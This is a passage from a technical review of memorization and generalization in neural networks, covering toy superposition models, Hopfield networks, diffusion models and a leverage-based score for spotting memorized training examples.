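for any number of examples and weights. One can store a weight for each feature, or a coefficient for each training example and compare new inputs with those examples, and the predictions are identical. Storing something about every example is thus no obstacle to generalizing. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that datapoint features "can (and very often do) generalize".

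If we remove the bottleneck and train a linear model to copy its input from T examples of the toy data, starting with all weights at zero, its output for a new input is always a combination of stored training examples. With 5,000 examples, these span about half of the 10,000-dimensional input space, so the model removes about half of the squared error on new inputs, compared with 0.05% for the pentagon of general features.

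The polygon does so badly on new inputs because its biases suppress partial matches along with interference, whereas the linear copier still responds faintly to partial matches. The polygon fails to generalize because it stores examples in a space so small that only a near-perfect match can produce an output. The objection therefore refutes the general theory that datapoint features mean overfitting, but the description of the two-dimensional network still holds.

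Olah recommended a related observation in Maloney, Roberts and Sully's 2022 model of scaling laws, which fits a linear predictor to random features of the data. Without label noise, swapping the number of features in the predictor with the number of training examples leaves the test loss unchanged, so a shortage of either limits the model in the same way. This symmetry concerns the size of the error and does not determine whether a particular network with a bottleneck should represent examples or features.

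### Thirty examples or 10,000 features

The LessWrong commenter asked whether the polygon was really "more memorizing, less generalizing" than the pentagon. The toy data can be described as containing either 10,000 sparse features, one for each input coordinate, or T sparse features, each a fixed combination of coordinates that is active in only one example. The experimenters know the first description is true because they generated the data that way, but the network is trained only on the examples.

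The commenter argued that when T is smaller than 10,000, the second description is simpler because it explains the same data with fewer features. Under that description, nothing the network learns about one example helps with another. The same is true of the first description if the examples hardly overlap, since each feature then occurs in only one example. To call one solution more general, we need to decide which kind of new data matters.

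That last point is correct. If the test data were the same 30 examples repeated, the polygon would reconstruct them perfectly and the pentagon would recover almost nothing.

The claim about simplicity is weaker. Thirty features are fewer than 10,000, but each of the thirty is a list of about ten coordinates and their values, so the second description contains as much detail as the examples. The claim is already less convincing by T = 5,000, when most features have recurred in several combinations, which would be a coincidence under the second description. The commenter's argument works best for a few dozen examples, because they have almost no overlap.

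Olah replied that only the feature solution beats chance on test loss here. This settles which solution suits the data the experimenters generated, although the margin is tiny. It does not show that anything in the network's 30 training examples favored the feature solution. Olah largely accepted this point and agreed that other sources of data could look the same in small samples but generalize differently.

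The disagreement then depends on what natural data are like. Olah expects language to contain an enormous number of very rare features, such as particular people, restaurants and street intersections, many of which occur in fewer than one in 10 million tokens. These features, together with repeated texts, would make parts of a huge dataset resemble the toy data. Olah described this as intuition, and the toy experiments cannot test it.

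### What counts as memorization

Another commenter in the same discussion objected to the word "memorization". If a Bible verse appears in many training documents, it will probably appear in new ones too, so a model that learns the verse has learned a real property of the data. This commenter would reserve the word for what the training set contains by accident, such as a string that occurs in one training example but has almost no chance of occurring in another sample. A large gap between training and test loss would be another sign of memorization.

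Olah used "memorization" to mean recitation, a more neutral term than "overfitting". The simplest mechanism would be a feature that activates when the preceding tokens match one exact pattern and predicts a particular next token. In this sense, a language model should memorize the Bible. It may also memorize spam that websites repeat to attract search engines, which one could call overfitting even though the repetition is a real property of the training data.

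Another commenter raised counterfactual memorization, a measure Zhang and colleagues introduced partly to filter out familiar phrases and other repeated text. A list of random identifiers would score higher than a page of the word "the", because a model can predict the page without having trained on it. Near-copies complicate the measure, and the commenter suggested removing every document that contains a given passage. But if one went on to remove every document about frogs, including those that never use the word, a drop in performance would show a failure to generalize about frogs.

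This suggests that memorization and generalization lie on a scale. If a simple rule picks out a small set of documents, and removing them from the training data destroys the model's performance on them, the model had memorized them. The more the rule has to generalize to find the documents, the more the model had generalized. The set has to be small because removing nearly all the training data would ruin any model. This proposal is informal, but it handles repeated passages better than removing one document at a time.

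The polygon of 30 examples counts as memorization on most of these definitions. It has almost no training loss and a test loss of about 1, and the network can no longer reconstruct an example if we remove it from the training set. But it fails the test that matters most to Olah, which is completing a stored example from part of it, as a language model does when it recites a text. The hand-built network reproduces a stored example when given all of it. If we delete one typical active feature, however, the hidden vector reaches only about 90% of the way to the example's corner, and the biases suppress any output below 98%.

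## The same switch in associative memories and image generators

A Hopfield network, the classic model of associative memory, can start from a partial or damaged version of a stored example and recover the original, which the polygon cannot do. If the stored examples share hidden features, the network can also switch from storing examples to storing features as the number of examples grows. A similar change occurs in diffusion models, a common type of image generator, although they probably store their examples differently from the toy network.

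### A memory that settles into stored patterns

A Hopfield network has N units, each with the value +1 or −1, and a connection between every pair. To store T patterns, the Hebb rule sets the connection between units i and j to

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ_ν ξ_νᵢ ξ_νⱼ

where ξ_νᵢ is the value of unit i in pattern ν. The connection is positive if the two units usually agree in the stored patterns and negative if they usually differ. During recall, each unit repeatedly takes the sign of the sum of the other units' values, weighted by its connections to them, until nothing changes. The network has stored a pattern if it returns to that pattern after someone flips a few of the units.

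Suppose a network of 1,000 units stores 100 random patterns and its current state matches one of them. That pattern pushes every unit towards its correct value with a strength of 1. The other 99 overlap with it slightly by chance, and together they add noise with a typical size of about 0.3, so fewer than one unit in 1,000 gets the wrong sign. With 200 patterns, the noise is about 0.45 and 1.3% of the units flip. Each flipped unit weakens the push on all the others, so the errors spread until the state no longer resembles the pattern. The limit for random patterns is about 0.138 patterns per unit, or 138 patterns here, and above it the network loses all of them at once.

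The noise is a form of interference, but this is not superposition in the sense used so far, because there are far fewer patterns than units.

### Examples made from hidden features

Negri, Lauditi and colleagues (2026), in *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, a revised version of work from 2023, replaced the random patterns with mixtures of D hidden features. Each feature f_k is a random list of N values of +1 or −1, and each example is

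ξ_νᵢ = sign( (1/√D) Σ_k c_νk f_kᵢ )

where the coefficients c_νk are random numbers drawn separately for each example. The network receives only the examples. Its behaviour depends on two ratios, the number of examples per unit (T/N) and the number of features per unit (D/N).

When T/N is small, the examples are stable states, as in an ordinary Hopfield network. The limit on T/N is below 0.138 because examples that share features overlap more than random patterns do, and it falls towards zero as D/N does. Above the limit, the network settles into states that resemble neither the examples nor the features. If D/N is below about 0.138, adding more examples eventually makes the features stable. This transition is first-order because the overlap between a feature and the state the network settles into jumps from zero to a large value.

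The Hebb rule explains why. Each connection records how often two units agree across the examples. With enough examples, the accidents of particular mixtures average out, and

(1/T) Σ_ν ξ_νᵢ ξ_νⱼ ≈ (2/π) (1/D) Σ_k f_kᵢ f_kⱼ

Apart from a constant factor, the right-hand side is what the Hebb rule gives for storing the D features directly. The network can therefore hold as many features as an ordinary Hopfield network can hold patterns, which is why 0.138 appears again. The researchers located the transitions with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and the results agreed well with simulations.

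The original team eventually attributed the toy network's irregular middle range to failed training. A Hopfield network also has a gap between the two regimes, but a fixed formula, the Hebb rule, sets its connections, so there is no training that could fail. A range in which a network represents neither examples nor features can therefore occur without an optimization problem. The team's diagnosis could still be right, because the Hebb rule isn't designed to find the best possible connections.

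The two systems also differ when there are too many features. The toy network represented five features and largely ignored the others. The Hebb rule weights all features equally and cannot drop any, so a Hopfield network with too many features never learns them, however many examples it receives.

### Unseen examples become stable

Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, changed the data so that each example contains exactly L features, each either added or subtracted. This is closer to the toy data, where an example had about ten active features. They simulated networks with 32,000 units and tested whether training examples, features and new mixtures of the same features were stable. When D/N was small enough, the results changed as follows:

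| Training examples per unit (T/N) | Training examples stable? | Features stable? | Unseen examples stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | No | No |
| Above the storage limit | No | No | No |
| Above the feature transition | No | Yes | No |
| Higher still | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The training examples become stable again, this time because they are mixtures of features the network has stored, not because it has stored each example individually. An ordinary Hopfield network also has stable states that are mixtures of three, five or another odd number of its stored patterns, but there they are unwanted. With 100 features, there are about 1.3 million different mixtures of three, and a large enough network can recognize any of them, even those it wasn't trained on.

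When each example mixes more features, the network needs more training data and the noise increases. The noise grows roughly as √(LD/N), where L is the number of features per example, D is the total number of features and N is the number of units. D can therefore grow in proportion to N if L stays fixed, but only as √N if every example contains every feature.

The mechanisms at the two ends of the table are different, but a test on training examples alone would give the same result for both, so telling them apart requires testing on unseen examples.

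### From stored patterns to generated images

During training, a diffusion model learns to recover images from copies with added noise. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, so like a Hopfield network it repeatedly corrects a corrupted input.

If the only aim is to minimize the training loss, the best possible response to a noisy image y is a weighted average of the training images:

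f(y) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−|y − xᵢ|² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the strength of the noise. When the noise is weak, the nearest training image gets almost all the weight. At σ = 0.2, an image whose squared distance from y is 1 less than another's gets about 270,000 times as much weight. A model that reached this solution could only reproduce its training images, so we need to explain why trained models usually produce new ones.

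Whether a diffusion model memorizes or generalizes depends partly on the size of its training set. In a two-dimensional example from *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025), a model trained on two points reproduced those points. With nine, it began to generate points that were not in the data. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) shows the same example with the training points on a circle. With 1,000 points, the outputs spread along the whole circle.

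Pham also trained image models on four standard collections, including handwritten digits and photographs of churches, and sorted their outputs into three types. A memorized output is very close to a training image. A spurious output is far from every training image, but the model repeatedly generates near-copies of it. A generalized output is not close to any training image or to the model's other outputs. As the training set grew, memorized outputs became rarer and generalized ones more common. Spurious outputs were most common near the boundary between memorization and generalization, like the unwanted stable states of an overloaded Hopfield network.

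Wider models made this transition at larger dataset sizes. This is good evidence that the trade-off between dataset size and network size in the toy experiments extends to realistic image models. It is weaker evidence about the bump in test loss, because Pham classified outputs by their distance to other images. The number of spurious outputs also depends on how many images are generated. Pham found more in a sample eight times the size of the training set than in one four times its size, although the overall pattern was the same.

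### What a small denoiser stores in its weights

None of this shows where a diffusion model keeps a memorized image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, worked this out for a network small enough to analyse, a two-layer denoising autoencoder:

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁ᵀx)

The weight matrices W₁ and W₂ each have one column for each of the m hidden units. A column of W₁ is the pattern that activates a unit, and the matching column of W₂ is what the unit adds to the output. The network receives a training example plus noise of strength σ. Training minimizes the squared difference between the network's output and the clean example, plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.

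Zhang and colleagues assume that the data form tight clusters whose centres all point more than 90 degrees apart. When the noise is weak compared with the separation between clusters, each hidden unit responds to only one cluster. The problem then splits into one linear problem per cluster, and they can solve each exactly. The solutions have W₁ = W₂, apart from a small correction, and take three forms.

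**At least as many hidden units as examples.** Each example counts as its own cluster, and the columns are scaled copies of the examples:

W₁ = W₂ = (r₁x₁, …, r_T x_T, 0, …, 0)

rᵢ² = (|xᵢ|² − Tλ) / (|xᵢ|⁴ + σ²|xᵢ|²)

Without a weight penalty, r² is 1/(1 + σ²) for examples of length 1. If the network returns the stored example at strength a, the loss is (1 − a)² from the output being too weak plus a²σ² from noise in the unit's activation. This sum is smallest at a = 1/(1 + σ²). With σ = 0.2, the network returns each example at 96% strength, and the loss is 0.038, compared with 1 for a network that outputs zeros.

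**Few hidden units and many examples.** Each cluster gets a group of units whose columns span the main directions in which its examples extend. Let M_k be the average of xxᵀ over the examples in cluster k. Without a weight penalty, the group's weights satisfy

W_k W_kᵀ ≈ M_k (M_k + σ²I)⁻¹

restricted to as many of the strongest directions as the group has units. If the examples have an average squared extent s along a direction, the network keeps a share s/(s + σ²) of the input in that direction. It therefore preserves directions in which the data vary much more than the noise and suppresses the others. Since these directions belong to the whole cluster, they also work for new examples. The researchers' bound on test loss includes a term that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples in the cluster.

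**Some examples duplicated.** If some clusters consist of copies of a single example and others contain many different examples, both kinds of column appear:

W₁ = W₂ = (r₁x₁, …, r_q x_q, W_{q+1}, …, W_K)

The first q columns store the duplicated examples, and the remaining groups represent the main directions of the other clusters. This closely resembles the toy network that kept one repeated example beside four general features. With a weight penalty, the general solution also implies that an example needs more than λT/|x|² copies to get its own column. For λ = 0.0001, examples of length 1 and T = 100,000, the threshold is ten copies. It grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, as in Jermyn's experiments, but here it comes from the weight penalty instead of competition with general features. The theorem takes the division of units among clusters as given, so it does not determine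 when an example would displace a general direction.

### Five faces and 10,000 faces

Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with σ = 0.2. When they trained the network on five faces, the columns of W₁, displayed as images, showed those five faces. With 10,000 faces, the columns showed patterns common to the whole dataset. Sets of such networks, trained at different noise levels, reproduced training faces when the dataset was small and generated new faces when it was large.

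The researchers picked the five faces because they were clearly separated. Compared with the other run, the large run also had 80 times as many updates, one-tenth the learning rate and a much weaker weight penalty. These differences probably don't explain the result, because longer training and a weaker penalty should make memorization easier.

The 10,000 faces did not meet the separation condition, so the result for general patterns seems to hold beyond the cases the theorem covers. The result for exact copies is less robust. When the researchers trained on a few overlapping faces, the columns became approximately a set of perpendicular directions from which the network could rebuild the faces, rather than copies of the faces themselves. As in the toy network, stored examples are easiest to see when the data are easy to separate.

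### One hidden unit for each example

The small denoiser supports the toy result. It is a different network trained on a different task, yet it also stores examples when data are scarce and general directions when they are plentiful, and duplicated examples can produce a mixture of both. However, it stores each example in its own hidden unit, without superposition. Henighan and colleagues considered this kind of lookup table wasteful.

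The difference comes from where the ReLU is. In the denoiser, the ReLU acts on the hidden units, and the output is a weighted sum of the columns of W₂. With two hidden units, all outputs lie in a plane, so the network cannot reproduce 30 examples at right angles to one another. The toy network applies its ReLU after expanding the hidden vector, so its outputs are not confined to a plane.

Unlike the polygon, the denoiser can complete a stored example. Suppose an example has ten equally strong active features and we delete one. The activation of the example's unit falls by 10%, and the output is the whole example, including the deleted feature, at 90% of its usual strength.

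The theorems allow little superposition in any case. In a d-dimensional space, at most d + 1 directions can all be more than 90 degrees apart, so there can be at most one more cluster than there are input dimensions. The toy data do not meet this 90-degree condition, because their values are never negative and so no two examples are more than 90 degrees apart.

The theorems are also about local minima, solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. They show that the memorizing and generalizing solutions exist, but not that they are the best solutions or that training will reach them. In the researchers' experiments, several common optimizers found the columns that copied examples, and changing the random seed mostly changed only the order of those columns.

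### Spiky activations in larger models

If a model stores an image in a single unit, that image should produce one very large activation and many small ones, whereas a general solution should spread the activity over several units. Zhang and colleagues looked for this difference in three trained models: a diffusion transformer trained on part of ImageNet, EDM trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.4. They added a little noise to a generated image, passed it through the model without a prompt and measured the standard deviation of the activations in one intermediate layer.

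Memorized images gave noticeably spikier activations in all three. The table includes the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen memorized image scores higher than a randomly chosen new one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Model | Memorized and new images tested | AUC | Memorized images detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 500 of each | 0.987 | 96.1% |
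| Diffusion transformer | 500 of each | 0.995 | 91.2% |
| EDM | 100 of each | 0.998 | 98.4% |

The scores are impressive, but leaving out ambiguous images made the transformer and EDM tests easier. The researchers counted an image as memorized if its similarity to a training image was above 0.9 and as new if it was below 0.5. On Stable Diffusion, an earlier method that needs the prompt scored almost the same, 0.986.

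A large standard deviation also does not show that one unit stores one image, since several units could produce the spikes together. Another measurement supports the theory more directly. When the researchers made small changes to the input near a memorized image, the output could change in only a few directions, which were dominated by the memorized image itself. Using a different method, Pham similarly found that memorized images sat in steep valleys that pulled nearby inputs back towards them.

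Memorized images were also harder to edit. Adding a new style's average activations changed ordinary images gradually, but memorized images barely changed until the addition was strong enough, and then they changed abruptly.

### Whether single neurons hold images

Turning neurons off is a more direct way to look for stored images. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) did this in layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that carry information from the prompt to the image. Among the prompts that reproduced a training image exactly, they traced 28 to a single neuron each and about two-thirds to five neurons or fewer. Turning off the identified neurons stopped most of the copying, while turning off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

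Some neurons served many images, so this is not strictly one unit per image. Two neurons, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the exact copies. Hintersdorf and colleagues thought that these neurons triggered the copying while other parts of the network carried it out. A neuron can therefore be necessary for recalling an image from its usual prompt without containing the image.

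*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, challenged the idea that the images had a fixed location. It compared many inputs that made Stable Diffusion produce the same memorized image. The activations from these inputs differed from one another about as much as those from prompts that produced different memorized images. Methods for finding the responsible weights also selected different weights for different inputs.

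These results are strong evidence against a simple lookup table in Stable Diffusion. They may still be compatible with the spiky activations, because the two groups measured activations at different noise levels. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared activations at the first denoising step, when the image is almost pure noise, whereas Zhang and colleagues used images with little noise. Different inputs could start the model on different paths that end in the same internal state, and Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

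Superposition would spread storage over many units, but other mechanisms could too. Establishing superposition would require finding a direction for each memorized image and showing that these directions share the same units, which none of these experiments did.

### Why memorization takes time

Many large diffusion models have enough parameters to memorize their training data, and doing so would lower their training loss. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) found that training usually stops before this happens. This helps explain why the models produce new images, along with dataset size and duplication.

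They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces and regularly generated images from them. They counted a generated image as memorized if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. With four million parameters, a network needed about 100,000 updates to generate good faces, whatever the size of the training set. Memorization began after about 300 updates per training image, which works out to about 300,000 updates for 1,000 images and three million for 10,000. With fewer than about 330 images, the network starts to copy them before it has learned to generate good faces.

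Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger datasets delayed memorization in proportion to their size even when every update used the whole training set. All networks had then seen each image equally often after the same number of updates, so the delay did not occur because networks see each image less often when there are more of them.

They attribute the delay to the shape of the function the network has to learn. The broad structure of the data is smooth, and gradient descent learns it quickly. The exact solution for a particular training set has sharp changes between neighbouring images, which take much longer to learn. The researchers calculated the learning speeds in a simplified model with random, fixed first-layer weights. The speeds fell into two groups, one that did not depend on the number of examples and a slower one that produced memorization, which came later as examples were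 added.

Doubling a network's width roughly halved both the training time it needed to generate good images and the time it needed to memorize its training data. With a fixed number of updates, a network twice as wide should therefore memorize datasets about twice as large. This fits Pham's finding that wider models switch at larger dataset sizes.

The test loss started to rise somewhat before the networks began to reproduce training images. With 32,768 training images, the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million updates. Bonnaire and colleagues do not report that the test loss fell again later in training, so these curves show the rise associated with memorization but not a full double descent.

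Jermyn's toy networks that learned general features and later lost them followed the same order. Bonnaire and colleagues also expect that, above some dataset size, a given network cannot memorize even with unlimited training, because it is not flexible enough to fit every image. The crossing at about 500,000 examples is a similar threshold for the two-dimensional network.

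## Looking for memorized examples in a trained classifier

Researchers who study memorization in image generators can start from images they know the model has copied. A classifier outputs only a label, so the search has to start inside the network. In a comment published alongside the paper by Henighan and colleagues, Olah proposed a score for finding memorized examples and tried it on a network that classifies handwritten digits. A few odd-looking digits scored highest. However, the score is a standard statistical measure of how unusual an input is, and Hobbhahn later found that an untrained network gives nearly the same results.

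### A score for each training example

Superposition is hard to study in a trained network because nobody has a list of the network's features. Datapoint features are an exception, because the training set lists all the possible ones. A researcher can run every training example through the network, record its hidden vector, and measure how much of the hidden space is used for that example alone.

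The dimensionality used for the toy network measures this along the example's own hidden vector. Olah expected that to be too strict for a real network. A memorized example would probably activate some general features as well, so its hidden vector would overlap with many others. Maximal data dimensionality, written D*, instead uses whichever direction makes the example stand out most:

D*ᵢ = max over v of (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

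Here v is any direction in the hidden space, and hᵢ and the sum are defined as before. The fraction is example i's share of the total squared activation along v. If v is the example's own direction, the fraction equals the earlier dimensionality, so D* is at least that large.

Olah's network had one hidden layer of 512 units and learned to classify the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set. Most digits had similar scores, with a few outliers at each end. The highest scores were almost 100 times the typical score and tended to belong to strange-looking digits. Olah raised the possibility that the network had memorized these digits and treated them as special cases, but called the evidence "far from conclusive".

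### The score is leverage

The best direction for every digit can be found without a search, although the task looks like 60,000 separate optimization problems. Hobbhahn, who repeated the trial with 50,000 digits, used gradient descent and found this tricky, because an unfinished search produces a plausible curve that leads to wrong conclusions.

Let S = Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, a table with one row and one column for each hidden unit. The bottom of the fraction is then vᵀSv. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the squared dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their squared lengths. Applied to S^(1/2)v and S^(−1/2)hᵢ, whose dot product is v · hᵢ, it gives

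(v · hᵢ)² ≤ (vᵀSv)(hᵢᵀS⁻¹hᵢ)

The fraction therefore cannot exceed hᵢᵀS⁻¹hᵢ, and it reaches this value at v = S⁻¹hᵢ. If some hidden units never activate, S has no inverse. The pseudoinverse S⁺, which inverts S only in the directions that the hidden vectors span, then takes its place:

D*ᵢ = hᵢᵀS⁺hᵢ

Statisticians call this quantity leverage. In linear regression, it measures how strongly an example pulls the fitted prediction towards its own target. *Computing Approximate ℓp Sensitivities* (Padmanabhan, Woodruff and Zhang, 2023) gives the same identity for the rows of any table of data.

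Leverage lies between 0 and 1 because the numerator is one of the terms summed in the denominator. It equals 1 when the example is the only one with any activation along some direction. The scores of all the examples add up to the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. Olah had suggested to Hobbhahn that a version of this rule could test whether the search had finished, since the scores should add up to the number of units that ever activate.

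A small case with two hidden dimensions shows how the score works.

| Example | Hidden vector | Dimensionality along its own direction | Best direction | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.33 | (1, −1) | 0.5 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.33 | (1, −1) | 0.5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.67 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Example C shares its first coordinate with A and B, but only C has any activation along the second, so its score is 1. A and B are identical and split the remaining dimension. C would still score 1 if its hidden vector were (1, 0.01). The score does not depend on the absolute size of the distinctive part or on whether that part affects the network's output.

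The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that the average leverage is p/n for n examples and rank p. For 512 units and 60,000 digits, this is about 0.0085. If Olah's typical digit scored close to the average, the strangest ones scored about 0.8. A single digit with that score would account for about 80% of the squared activation of all 60,000 digits along some direction. At most 640 digits could score that high, because the scores of all the digits sum to 512.

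### High scores without memorization

Olah noted that D* is closely related to an example's probability under a Gaussian fitted to the activations. For a Gaussian centred on zero, the log-likelihood of example i is a constant minus T·D*ᵢ/2, where T is the number of training examples. A high D* therefore means that the example's hidden vector is improbable given all the others.

*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) also uses leverage this way, to choose varied training text for language models. The score gives more weight to directions that are rarer in the text already collected, so a candidate text can score highly before any model has trained on it.

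In the toy network, a search for high D* scores can miss memorized examples and flag unmemorized ones. When the network stores 30 examples in a polygon, it has memorized all of them, but each has a D* of only 2/30, so none stands out. With 5,000 examples and a pentagon of features, the 25 or so examples that contain one of the five features account for most of the available total of 2. They can score up to about 0.08 each, or 200 times the average, although the network represents them by general features and hasn't memorized them.

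*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) calculates leverage for features instead of examples in the same kind of toy network. More frequent features have higher leverage there. The sum counts each feature once, however often it occurs, so a high feature score does not indicate rarity.

### Hobbhahn's tests

Hobbhahn first computed D* for the toy network at different dataset sizes. The curves of sorted scores were high and flat for small datasets, where every example had its own direction, and lower and sloping for large ones. Hobbhahn regarded this as mild evidence that D* tracks the switch from memorization to general features. The change in shape is more informative than the drop in height, which is not evidence because the average score must be 2/T for any network that uses both hidden dimensions. The curves for large datasets also began with a plateau, as expected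 if the examples containing learned features had the highest scores.

Hobbhahn then trained digit classifiers under different conditions and used rank correlation to compare how they ranked the digits. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| What Hobbhahn changed | Effect on D* |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Nearly identical curves; rank correlation above 0.87 for every pair of networks |
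| Number of hidden units | Similar shape, with higher scores in wider networks; rankings agreed best between networks of similar width |
| Number of training digits | Flatter curves for larger datasets |
| Weight decay | Almost none |
| Length of training | Almost none, even compared with the untrained network |

Networks with different starting weights agree on D*, which shows that it is reproducible. But all these networks processed the same images, so they would also agree if the score mainly measured something about the images. Hobbhahn found that this clearly happens without one of Olah's steps, rescaling every image to the same length. Digits drawn with thick strokes then look like exceptions, because they switch on more pixels and so tend to produce longer hidden vectors, which raises leverage.

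The weight decay result is harder to reconcile with memorization. Hobbhahn expected stronger weight decay to reduce memorization and flatten the curve, but it had almost no effect, and the small change was in the opposite direction.

Misclassified digits are an even clearer problem for treating D* as a measure of memorization. A network that gives a training digit the wrong label has not memorized the right one, so these digits should be rare among the highest scores, and Hobbhahn expected them to have the lowest. They were spread almost evenly over the whole range. In networks that had trained only briefly, they were slightly more common among the high scores, as one would expect if D* measures unusualness, since unusual digits are harder to classify.

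### Why training hardly matters

Hobbhahn also tracked the scores over the first ten updates of a network trained on 5,000 digits in batches of 500. The curve barely changed, and the ranking stayed very close to the untrained network's. Hobbhahn had no good explanation, but suggested that either the network's features change little during training or the score is flawed.

This is partly because multiplying every hidden vector by the same invertible matrix leaves all the leverages unchanged. If the hidden layer had no ReLU or biases and at least as many units as there are pixels, then, except in degenerate cases, D* would equal the leverage of the raw images whatever the weights were, and training could not change it.

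The actual network has a ReLU and fewer units than pixels, so its weights matter, but random weights still preserve much of the structure of the data. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) proves that random ReLU layers shrink some distances more than others, depending on the angles between inputs, yet keep enough information to recover the original data. An image unlike the others will therefore tend to have an unusual hidden vector even before training. Training may also have changed the hidden layer very little. *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that in a regime called lazy training, a network's features stay almost fixed at their starting values. It is unclear whether Hobbhahn's networks were in this regime.

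An untrained network has memorized nothing, so if it scores a digit as highly as the trained network does, the score alone doesn't show that training led to memorization. The odd digits in Olah's trial may still be memorized, since unusual examples are good candidates, but showing this would require separate evidence.

Researchers have found the same weakness in other methods for studying networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed randomizing a network's weights to test methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a decision. If the highlighted parts do not change, the method is not showing what the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders, a tool for extracting features from a language model's activations. Common quality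 scores for the features were often about as high for random models as for trained ones. A different measure did separate them, showing that features from random models responded mainly to one or a few specific tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

That suggests it would be better to compare each digit's D* score before and after training. A digit whose score rose sharply would be a stronger candidate for memorization than one that scored highly from the start.

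### Retraining without the example

The direct test for memorization is the counterfactual measure described earlier, applied to labels instead of text. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) uses it on image classifiers. An unusual-looking digit has a memorization score of zero if networks trained without it classify it as accurately as networks trained with it.

Removing one example at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (50,000 small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They trained each network on a random 70% of the training set.

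Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of ImageNet examples had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Examples with high scores were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, which supports the idea that unusual examples are more likely to be memorized. MNIST had much less memorization. They found only 35 pairs in which a memorized training digit clearly helped networks classify a particular test digit, compared with 1,015 such pairs of images in CIFAR-100. A digit classifier is therefore a poor place to test a detector of memorized examples.

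*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) compares a geometric score other than D* with Feldman and Zhang's memorization results for CIFAR-100. An example scores high when the rest of the training set covers its position in the network's output space well, and the score correlated negatively with memorization. Making the same comparison for D*, with an untrained network as a baseline, would show whether D* predicts memorization and whether training makes it a better predictor.

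### Leverage combined with error

Leverage has since become part of more complete measures. In *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*, Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2025) studied networks that predict fluid flow. They measured how learning from one moment of a flow would change predictions at that moment, which is a form of leverage, and at other moments. The effect on other moments faded quickly as the time between them grew, although the same physical laws apply throughout. They concluded that the networks had learned to interpolate between nearby states rather than apply a general rule. Unlike this study, D* does not measure how learning from one example affects predictions on others.

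The closest successor to Olah's idea comes from research on privacy. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, predict which examples are most exposed to such attacks. They start from an exact result for linear regression:

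eᵢ = (1 − ℓᵢ) e₋ᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the leverage of example i, eᵢ is the model's error on it, and e₋ᵢ is the error if the model trains without it. At a leverage of 0.8, leaving the example out makes the error five times as large. At 0.0085, the error grows by less than 1%. But if the other examples already predict the target perfectly, both errors are zero, whatever the leverage. An example has to be both unusual and hard to predict before training on it makes much difference.

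Dorseuil and colleagues therefore combine the two. For linear regression, one version of their score is 2eᵢ²ℓᵢ/(1 − ℓᵢ), and they use similar formulas for the last layer of a deep network. To test the scores, they trained 200 networks on random halves of each dataset and used them to identify the 1% of examples most exposed to a strong attack. The table gives the share of those examples that appeared in the top 5% of each score. A random ranking would place about 5% of them there.

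| Data and model | Training loss alone | Leverage and error combined |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small image network | 53.7% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, deeper image network | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Blood-cell images, only the last layer trained | 74.3% | 90.4% |
| Film reviews, only the last layer trained | 10.7% | 8.2% |

The combined score did better than loss alone in seven of the eight settings tested, and computing it was at least 1,000 times faster than training the 200 networks. The comparison did not include leverage alone as a score, so we can't tell from these results how well D* would have done. But they do show that a single trained network contains useful information about which examples retraining would expose.

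The combined score still missed nearly two-thirds of the most exposed examples in CIFAR-100. One likely reason is that it uses only the last layer. When Feldman and Zhang kept the earlier layers of a trained network fixed and retrained only the last one, they found 38 CIFAR-100 examples with memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. They concluded that most memorization happens in earlier layers, which place a memorized example close to others of its class before it reaches the last layer. In a deep network, such an example could have ordinary leverage in the last hidden layer because the network has memorized it.

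## Language models: how much they memorize and when test loss rises

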